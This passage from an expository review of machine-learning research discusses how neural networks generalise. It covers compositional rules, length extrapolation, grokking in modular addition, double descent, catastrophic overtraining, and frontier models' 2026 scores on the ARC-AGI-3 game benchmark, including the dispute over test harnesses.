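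Li and Webb tested whether a network had learned the pattern itself or something about the particular words. They measured the average difference in the network's internal numbers between ABA and ABB examples. They then added this difference to the internal numbers while the network worked on an ABA example, and subtracted it for an ABB example. If the network stores the pattern separately from the words, this should switch its answer to the one the other pattern requires.

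With a vocabulary of 100 words, the answer switched only 5% of the time, even though the network was solving the task. With 500 words or more it switched almost every time. Adding rules helped as well. At 100 words, networks that trained on ten patterns instead of two switched 95% of the time. (Some networks with small vocabularies also came to use the pattern after much longer training, in a late change that resembles grokking.)

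They also designed some training sets to allow a shortcut, by using each word only as an A or only as a B. Suppose "cat" and "pen" are always A, and "dog" and "cup" are always B. A network can then repeat the first word of the new pair if the third word is an A-word, and otherwise repeat the second. This always works in training but fails when the roles are swapped. After "dog cat cat, cup pen" the right answer is "pen", but the shortcut gives "cup". Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on ordinary tests and failed when the roles were swapped. Networks with larger vocabularies passed both tests, presumably because learning one pattern is easier than learning the role of every word.

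A plain network without attention did all this too, though it needed about twice as many training steps. This is some evidence against the view that a network can learn abstract rules only if an engineer builds the right structure into it. It doesn't fully answer Marcus, however, because even the plain network used a single shared table of codes for words in every position, and the test words came from its training vocabulary.

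### Longer problems

Tong's models did well on new maps but badly on long routes. They succeeded 77.4% of the time on routes of 21 to 30 steps, which were longer than any in training, and only 53.0% of the time on routes of 31 to 40 steps.

One might expect some decline simply because a long route contains more places to go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves, both short enough to be familiar, and gave the model the halves separately. For the longest routes it solved both halves 79.6% of the time. If that were the only difficulty, it should have managed the whole route about as often. In fact, when it could solve both halves, it found the whole route only 58.9% of the time. Adding the 6.1% of cases in which it found the whole route but failed at least one half gives the total:

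$$0.796 \times 0.589 + 0.061 = 0.530$$

So the model often could not join up two things that it could do separately.

Making routes of 32 or 34 steps about 1% of the training data raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the model worse. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best result from ordinary training on correct routes. Drawing ten answers and keeping the shortest raised success at every length, but success still fell as routes got longer.

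The same weakness appears in other experiments. After the training that solved the "jump" problem, Lake and Baroni's network still got every command wrong on the part of SCAN that requires longer outputs than those in training. Zhao's models, trained on strings of four letters, failed on strings of three or five. They tended to add or drop letters, which seemed to push the length back towards four.

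Voigt and colleagues mention one explanation from earlier theoretical work, that a transformer learns a method that works at any length only if that method is simpler, for a transformer, than a shortcut tied to the positions it has trained on. This would explain why failures at new lengths are common but not inevitable. Lake and Baroni's network, whose training puzzles had given it suitable practice, did handle longer phrases in the invented language, getting 77.8% correct, compared with 72.5% for people.

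Tong's models had to write the route without working anything out first. A model that could make notes, try a route and go back might do better on long ones, but the experiment did not test this.

### New rules

When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on one operation and tested it on another that was not in its training data, it scored zero. This is unsurprising, because the model had no information about what the new operation did, and a person in the same position could only have guessed. The result shows that these models can't work out what an operation does without any information about it, an ability no one had claimed they had.

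A fairer test gives the model some information about the new rule. Zhao's models quickly learned unfamiliar operations after further training on examples amounting to about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that success depends on similar patterns in the training data. One could equally say that the models already had most of what they needed. Lake and Baroni's best network worked out some new rules from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. But the same method failed completely on a related test with new and more complex sentence structures.

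Zhao and colleagues try to explain all these results by one quantity, $\Delta$, which measures how much the training and test distributions differ. It runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. They prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2B\Delta + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

where $B$ is the largest loss possible. This is a ceiling, so it can promise success when $\Delta$ is small, but it cannot predict failure when $\Delta$ is large. If a combination of operations never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1, and the theorem says only that the loss is at most about $2B$. The loss can't exceed $B$ anyway. By the same measure, Tong's new maps were also as far from the training data as possible, and the models succeeded there. Evidently it matters what has changed between training and test, and a single measure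 of overlap misses this.

### High scores without the rule

A physics experiment from July 2026 shows how a network can appear to withstand a shift when it has learned very little. Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026), in *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, simulated 12 tiny magnets, some of which influence one another. A network receives a record of how the magnets change over time and must identify which of the 66 possible pairs are linked. In the main experiment 25 pairs were linked, so a program that answers "no link" for every pair gets the other 41 right and scores 62.1%.

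After training at one temperature, a transformer scored about 90% on new records at that temperature, about 75% at the coldest setting and below 62.1% at the hottest. It kept predicting roughly as many links as its training examples contained, between 18 and 23, but put more and more of them in the wrong places. A convolutional network predicted only about three links and got most of its score from predicting no link. Its score started near 63% and changed much less than the transformer's, which made it look more robust.

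When Zhu and colleagues changed which magnets were linked, all five types of network scored lower than they would have by always answering "no link". This isn't strong evidence that networks can't learn the physics, because these networks trained on at most 50 patterns of links, and there are about $10^{18}$ ways to choose 25 pairs out of 66. Heat also weakens the magnets' influence on one another, so at high temperatures the records contain less information for any method to use. When the researchers linked exactly half the pairs, several networks predicted about the right number of links, so the tendency to answer "no link" came partly from the data.

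Networks can be tested for such habits on several shifts at once, on the assumption that a network which has learned the real rule will pass every test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found that success on one test was a poor guide to success on another. They took two families of ready-made language models, OPT and OLMo2, trained them further on 128 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. The largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one collection and 49.7% on another, called PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored much higher than OPT on PAWS, at 69.6%, but much lower on a collection of science questions, at 60.7% against OPT's 76.8%.

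Some models are better overall, so Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through its training and subtracted the part of its gains on other tests that its score on the original task would predict. The remaining gains went together for some pairs of tests, but for others a gain on one came with a loss on the other, and the same pair could behave differently in different models. Larger models were no more consistent, at least up to about 30 billion weights. A claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" therefore means little unless the distributions are listed.

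### From small models to large ones

It is disputed whether these findings apply to the leading LLMs. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke objected that Zhao and colleagues had drawn sweeping conclusions from a model with about 600,000 weights, which he considered far too few for reasoning. Hsiao and Dutta (2025) lend his objection some support in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, where they found that reasoning improved markedly in models above about 1.6 billion weights. However, the models they compared also differed in their training data, so size may not fully explain the improvement.

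The revised version of Zhao's paper includes models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch on the letter puzzles, and two pretrained LLMs, with 8 and 14 billion weights, that the researchers trained further on the puzzles. All showed a similar pattern. This weakens the objection about size, but the models trained from scratch had still seen only letter puzzles. The two LLMs had already been trained on a wide range of text, but further training on a narrow task may have narrowed their behaviour. A more informative test would be to explain the two operations to an LLM in plain English and ask it to combine them.

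Goedecke also argued that the puzzles require computation rather than reasoning, because solving them never involves making a choice or going back to correct a mistake. That is a fair criticism of the paper's title. Still, a model that can't do two familiar operations in a new combination lacks something that reasoning needs. His third complaint was that the paper never compares its models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field. Lake and Baroni did make such a comparison. People were far from perfect but got most of the new phrases right, whereas Zhao's models got almost none of the new combinations right.

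Larger models also write reasoning that doesn't match how they reach their answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This is a good reason not to treat the written steps as a record of the model's thinking, but it doesn't show whether the answers came from memory.

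The finding most likely to carry over to LLMs is that variety in the training data matters. Tong and colleagues tested this by further training an LLM with 7 billion weights on about 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two categories. In one category, its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many different sets of operations as possible, but only to 72% when they used the same budget for ten solutions per problem. Li and Webb's small networks also developed one of the three mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in LLMs working on similar patterns, though not the other two.

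Tong's result on reinforcement learning is less likely to carry over, for a reason given in the paper. Reinforcement learning helps most when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. A computer can find a shortest route about as easily as it can check one, so there was little to gain from reinforcement learning. In much of mathematics, checking an answer is far easier than finding one.

If variety in the training data is what matters, the failures of small, narrowly trained models are a poor guide to LLMs, whose training is much broader. But Voigt and colleagues think that a model trained on most of the internet has something close to almost any test problem in its training data, so its success may still be interpolation between similar examples. They also found that each further gain in their own models required multiplying the computing power, although those models had at most eight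 layers and wrote no intermediate steps.

To decide between these readings, researchers would have to know what was missing from a large model's training data, but few developers publish the data. OLMo2's training data are public, but they were too large for Boglioni and colleagues to search directly for their test questions, and most of their indirect checks for whether the model had already seen the questions were inconclusive.

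## Overtraining and what it does to generalisation

What a network learns depends on how long it trains as well as on how varied its data are. People use "overtraining" to mean three different things. The first is fitting the noise in the data, which often makes a network worse on new examples. The second is continuing to train after the network already gets every training example right, which can make it much better on new examples. The third is training a language model on more text than would make the most efficient use of the computing power, which makes it better at predicting text but sometimes harder to adapt afterwards.

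### Fitting the noise

Suppose the true rule is $y = x$, and someone measures $y$ at each whole number $x$ from 0 to 10. Each measurement is off by 0.1, alternately too high and too low. The best-fitting straight line differs from the true rule by less than 0.01. A polynomial with eleven coefficients can pass through all eleven measurements exactly, but halfway between the first two, where the right answer is 0.5, it gives −1.93. The polynomial fits the measurement errors as well as the rule, which statisticians call overfitting.

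Textbooks used to conclude from such cases that giving a model more adjustable numbers first reduces its error on new examples, as the model captures more of the real pattern, and then increases the error, as the model starts to capture noise. They placed the best model at the bottom of this U-shaped curve, so they advised keeping the model small or stopping training early.

Using large networks goes against this advice, because they have plenty of room for noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". A network with about 1.6 million weights learned all the random labels, but scored 9.78% on test photographs, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings,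 it again got every training photograph right, but scored 85.75% on the test. A larger network learned 95% of about a million random labels on ImageNet.

The network could have memorised the true labels too, yet it learned something that worked on new photographs. The guarantee from ordinary learning theory doesn't explain this. The number of examples it requires grows with $\ln |H|$, where $H$ is the list of rules the learner could pick. If the network can fit any labelling of 50,000 photographs, $H$ contains at least $10^{50{,}000}$ rules and $\ln |H|$ is at least 115,000. The formula then requires more than 115,000 photographs even to guarantee an error below 100%.

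So the explanation has to include the network's inductive bias and the regularities in real labels. Two standard precautions against overfitting, randomly cropping the photographs and constantly shrinking the weights, raised the score only from 85.75% to 89.05%, which means most of the generalisation happens without them.

When there is no rule to find, the training examples do not determine how the network responds to other inputs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on photographs they had not seen.

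The eleven measurements also help explain why very large models can do better than medium-sized ones. Only one polynomial with eleven coefficients passes through all eleven points, and it swings wildly between them. A more flexible model can fit the points in many ways, some of them harmless. Joining the points with straight lines, for example, fits every measurement exactly and is never off by more than 0.1. If training tends to find one of the harmless fits, adding flexibility helps again.

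*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named the resulting pattern double descent, because the error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found it in image networks of increasing width, trained with 15% of the labels wrong. The error peaked at about the width where the network could only just fit the training set. In a large network, the same pattern could occur during training, with overfitting appearing and then going away as training continued. For some translation models near the peak, 4.5 times as much data made the results worse, because the models were now only just large enough to fit it.

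*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that double descent also occurs in linear models, and traces it back to three decades before its rediscovery. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear when developers scale up language models, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early prevent it. Still, double descent shows that a network can fit its training data perfectly and generalise well. But all these tests used new examples from the same source as the training data, so they have little bearing on extrapolation.

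### Training on after the examples are fitted

Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 past a full turn. There are $113^2$, or 12,769, pairs of numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested them on the rest.

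Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100% after around 10,000. Stopping at 5,000 epochs would have suggested that the network could only memorise. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI had described this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and called it grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

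Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds:

1. It turns each number $a$ into an angle, $k \times a/113$ of a full turn, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Full turns don't change an angle, so 120 and 7 come out the same.
2. It combines the two numbers with the rules of trigonometry, such as $\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for $a + b$.
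3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes the cosine of the angle for $a + b - c$. This is 1, the largest possible value, when $c$ is right.
4. It does this for several values of $k$ and adds up the results.

With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998, so the two would be hard to tell apart. The network used $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. If these five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores −1.97.

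Nobody programmed this method, which uses Fourier analysis, the description of patterns as sums of waves. To check that the network relied on it, the researchers removed everything from the network's output except the waves belonging to the five values, and the loss fell by 70%. Removing the waves for any one of the five values made the loss much higher.

The researchers could also track how the method developed. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised. The Fourier method then gradually took over on the training pairs until about epoch 9,400, but accuracy on the held-out pairs hardly moved because the memorised answers were still interfering. Then the memorised part faded and held-out accuracy rose suddenly, at the end of a gradual change in the network.

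Both methods give the right answers on the training pairs, so the loss on those pairs is nearly the same for both. According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay determines which one the network ends up using. Each training step shrank every weight by 0.1%, so a weight that received no other updates would lose 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. The Fourier method needs smaller weights than memorising 3,830 pairs separately, so the shrinking affects it less. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking with no weight decay and with weights that kept growing, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

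The delay also depends on having little data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, and notes that networks trained on a larger share generalise without the long delay. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changes in the training set-up have also produced networks that add in different ways.

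### How far a grokked rule reaches

The held-out pairs come from the same table as the training pairs. With 30% of the table, each number appears as the first of a pair in about 34 training examples. Some held-out pairs are also just training pairs in reverse. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), which used addition modulo 61, this was true of about a third of them. (Held-out accuracy rose in a version without any such pairs as well, though that version trained on more of the table.)

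Grokking therefore shows that a network can replace memorised answers with a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule works outside the training distribution. Nanda's network had no input for the number 113. If every pair containing 50 had been missing from its training data, gradient descent would never have given 50 the right angle, much as Marcus's network never learned to copy the last digit. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies models that read the sum as text and fail when it appears in an unfamiliar position.

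Researchers have used facts instead of numbers to test how widely grokked rules generalise. Suppose a network learns separately that Ana's teacher is Boris and that Boris was born in Riga. To say where Ana's teacher was born, it must combine the two facts, and in these experiments it had to do so without writing out any intermediate steps. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that after very long training, transformers could combine facts in new ways, but only if those facts had appeared in other combinations during training. The networks looked up the first fact in their early layers and the second in their later ones, but they had stored facts seen only in isolation in the early layers alone. When the task was to compare two facts, such as two people's ages, both lookups took place in the same layers, and the networks succeeded even with facts they had never compared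 before.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, removed this obstacle by using transformers that repeat the same weights in every layer. They invented 40,000 facts and left 2,000 of them out of all the combined training questions. The network had fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps, but needed about a million to reliably answer combined questions about those 2,000 facts.

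Next they taught it 2,000 new facts. It could soon use a new fact as the first step of a combination, but not as the second, so it had learned something narrower than "look up one fact, then the other". A person who understood the question could use the fact in either step. He and colleagues also got an equally good network in 300,000 steps by including the isolated facts in enough combined questions, so in their experiments grokking was a slow way to make up for missing data.

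*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (October 2026) is more encouraging. It got models similar to GPT-2, an early language model, to combine facts that had never appeared in a combination. It did this with ordinary layers and no extra combined questions, changing only how the training data presented the single facts. As with the experiments on letters and street maps, a failure that looked like a limit of the network came at least partly from its data.

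### Grokking in language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking may matter for LLMs because developers are running out of good new text, and more training on the same text might improve generalisation. But ordinary pretraining uses most of its text only about once, so it lacks the long repetition during which small networks grok.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, using copies saved during pretraining. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed there, then matched groups of passages with similar test questions. Scores on the questions rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, at different times for different groups. However, they had grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, so each group was bound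 to show a rise at some point.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) raises two other objections. Li and colleagues trained each saved copy further before testing it, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone, and they tracked memorisation without a comparable set of held-out examples. Muckatira and colleagues trained small language models and tested whether they gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in pairs such as "the girls sleep" and "the girls sleeps". They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest.

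For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% on the pairs with familiar phrases before they reached it on the others. A sixth kind showed no delay. This fits the idea that models memorise phrases first and learn the rule later. But familiar phrases probably contain more common words, which models learn sooner anyway, and the researchers' check against random splits of the pairs doesn't rule this out. The delays also occurred within the first 2,000 steps of training, when the models were still far from fitting all their text. It is still uncertain whether LLMs show anything like the long wait and sudden jump that Nanda reported.

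### More text than is compute-optimal

Developers of language models use "overtraining" in a third way. A fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind estimated that the best balance, called compute-optimal, was about 20 tokens for each weight. A model with 8 billion weights should then train on 160 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has that many weights, on 15 trillion:

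$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}875 \text{ tokens per weight}$$

That is about 94 times the recommended amount. The reason is that a smaller model takes less computation to use. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the same computing power could have trained a model with 77 billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens. By the 2022 estimate, the larger model would have predicted text better, but it would need almost ten times as many calculations for each word it generated.

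Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that models kept improving throughout pretraining, but that longer pretraining could leave them worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens ended up about 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, though the losses here were small. It has little to do with overfitting, since the extra tokens are mostly new text.

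Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any later change in its weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models, the damage grew with the number of tokens the models had trained on. They also worked out why in a simplified network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weakest last. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. But if someone later adds noise of size $\gamma$ to the weights of a network $d$ units wide, having learned that pattern adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the damage. The total effect on the loss is

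$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss measured after the model is modified by 3, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Only weak patterns remain to be learned late in training, so further training keeps improving the unmodified model but makes the modified one worse.

The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This larger model may not have trained long enough to show it, because it was trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500.

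Later work suggests that the number of tokens is only part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame the learning rate, the fraction of the loss's slope that training subtracts from each weight at every step. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$ when a weight is $w$ away from its best value. The sharpness $h$ measures how quickly the loss rises as the weight moves away. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta h$ is more than 2, the weight overshoots further every time, so training can settle only where $h$ is below $2/\eta$.

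Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this improves the final loss. Cutting it to a tenth allows training to settle where the loss is ten times as sharp, so a small later change to the weights does more harm. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, and the amount the model forgot when trained further jumped just when the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. In Springer's experiments with small models, the learning rate always ended at zero, yet sensitivity to weight changes still rose with the number of tokens. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

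If the learning rate is largely to blame, the damage is avoidable. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) never lowered the learning rate during pre-training. Their model with 8 billion weights scored 0.8 points below the best conventionally trained model on standard tests before further training, but 1.1 points above the best such model after training on instructions. They found the same advantage in models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

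Springer and Rofin call tests of general skills, such as ARC, "out-of-distribution", but they mean only that the later training did not target those skills. Lower scores on these tests are a sign of forgetting. The later training did target following instructions, so the drop in that skill is a sign that the model had become harder to train further. Neither result shows that long pretraining makes a model worse at extrapolating. These results matter more to people who think an AGI must keep learning after it is deployed.

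### Rules and memory in the same weights

A network can score perfectly on its training data by learning a general rule, by memorising the examples, or by doing some of both. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks learned every label, including the wrong ones, but still did better than chance on new photographs. Their test scores fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that when training included altered copies of each picture, even networks trained on entirely random labels learned useful features in most of their layers and fitted the labels only in the last ones.

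A network that has memorised a lot may therefore still have learned rules, and a late jump in accuracy does not show that it has learned one. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a network's accuracy curve looked just like grokking, but the network was not finding the intermediate fact (Boris, in the example above), and it failed to combine new facts with old ones. They discovered this by looking inside the network and by giving it new facts to use, neither of which an ordinary held-out test does.

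An LLM doesn't have room to memorise most of its training text. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3-8B takes up 16 billion bytes. Its training text, at about four bytes per token, came to 60 trillion bytes, 3,750 times as much, and no known method compresses text nearly that far. The model can store passages that recur often, such as famous speeches, but for everything else it has to rely on patterns that many passages share. Overtraining in the developers' sense works against memorisation, because more text per weight leaves even less room to store each passage. The patterns may still fail outside the text they came from, as when a network that has grokked addition modulo 113 can't add modulo 114.

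## How frontier models handle unfamiliar games and languages

Some researchers test the leading models on tasks meant to be unlike anything in their training data. Two examples from 2026 are a set of invented video games and a set of programming problems in languages that hardly anyone uses. Early in the year the leading models failed almost completely at both, but by September one of them had a nearly perfect score on the games.

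### From puzzles to games

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People need about 30 seconds on average. The puzzles are unrelated to the science questions that are also called ARC.

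LLMs did badly on these puzzles for years, even as the models grew. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that changed with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25%.

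By then ARC's designers suspected that models' training data included ARC material. Models receive ARC puzzles as tables of numbers, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Its training data presumably included a good deal of ARC material.

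Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this kind of preparation. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. Almost every hidden puzzle would then closely resemble one the model had practised on. According to the technical paper, something like this probably happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it.

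### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 games, of which 110 are hidden. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The screen changes only when the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

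The designers also tried to make the games unlike one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones, and harder.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the median person who completed a level needed $h$ actions and the player needs $a$, the score for that level is

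$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a limit of 115%. Taking twice as many actions as the median person therefore earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, a player who matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said that humans score 100%, but most testers could not finish every game. ARC Prize only required that at least two of about ten testers could finish each game at the first attempt. Its records for the public games show 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records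 that the average tester scored 48%, so a machine that scores 100% has done much better than a typical person.

### Under 1% in March, 99.9% in September

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the hidden games, at 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of their play to find out why.

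Both models repeatedly mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves following rules that did not apply. They often identified what a key did without working out what it was for. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, because the level could be won despite the error. It kept to the same theory on the second level and got no further. This is roughly what sceptics would have predicted, since the models were relying on the nearest thing in their training data.

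The scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results on hidden games under two test conditions, which ARC Prize began reporting side by side in September. The figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its other reports, except for the last three models' standard scores, which come from Faisal.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
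| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(*Results* does not state the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was evidently not the standard one.)

With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more actions than people.

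Astra also invented a notation for its notes. In one game it had to adjust coloured mechanisms in the right order, and it wrote the plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another it recorded its position, the direction it faced and what it was carrying. Other models had made similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then one for fighting, one for predicting patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The testers who set the human baseline had no such tools, so the results can't be fairly compared with theirs. But the test does show that Astra could build an account of a game's rules and correct it, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do four months earlier.

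### The dispute over the harness

The same model scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in the other. The difference may come from the harness, which controls, among other things, what information is retained from one move to the next. OpenAI looked into this in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but could hardly play these games.

It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, which left room for at most 42 screens of 4,096 cells each. OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score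 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and leaves it to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter instead uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning. ARC Prize tested Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort. Effort hardly affected the score in the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at "low", but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. Perhaps a model with reasoning turned off reasons more in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

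Astra scored better with the adapter and also cost less to run. The 55 games cost $18,817 with the adapter and $26,098 without it, or about $342 and $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra used few moves, but it still cost far more than a person.

In response to OpenAI's July results, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet's distinction seems right. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that lets a model do the same makes the comparison with people fairer. But measuring progress between models requires matching conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s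 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, when the comparable figure was 62.7%.

Harnesses built for the games can raise scores even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games with its weights unchanged. The researchers reran games that had scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat.

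It is also hard to tell how much of such a score is due to the model rather than the harness. When ARC Prize tested an earlier purpose-built harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness's designers had seen only three of the public games, and their strategies evidently suited some games but not others.

### Learned during play, or practised beforehand?

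Astra scored 37 points lower with the standard harness, which discards its reasoning between moves. If the solutions had already been stored in its weights, the drop should have been small. Some of the loss may have come from forgetting where it was in a plan, but Astra must have worked out much of what it needed while it played. The gap, which critics cite against the 99.9% score, is therefore some of the best evidence that the model was learning new rules during use.

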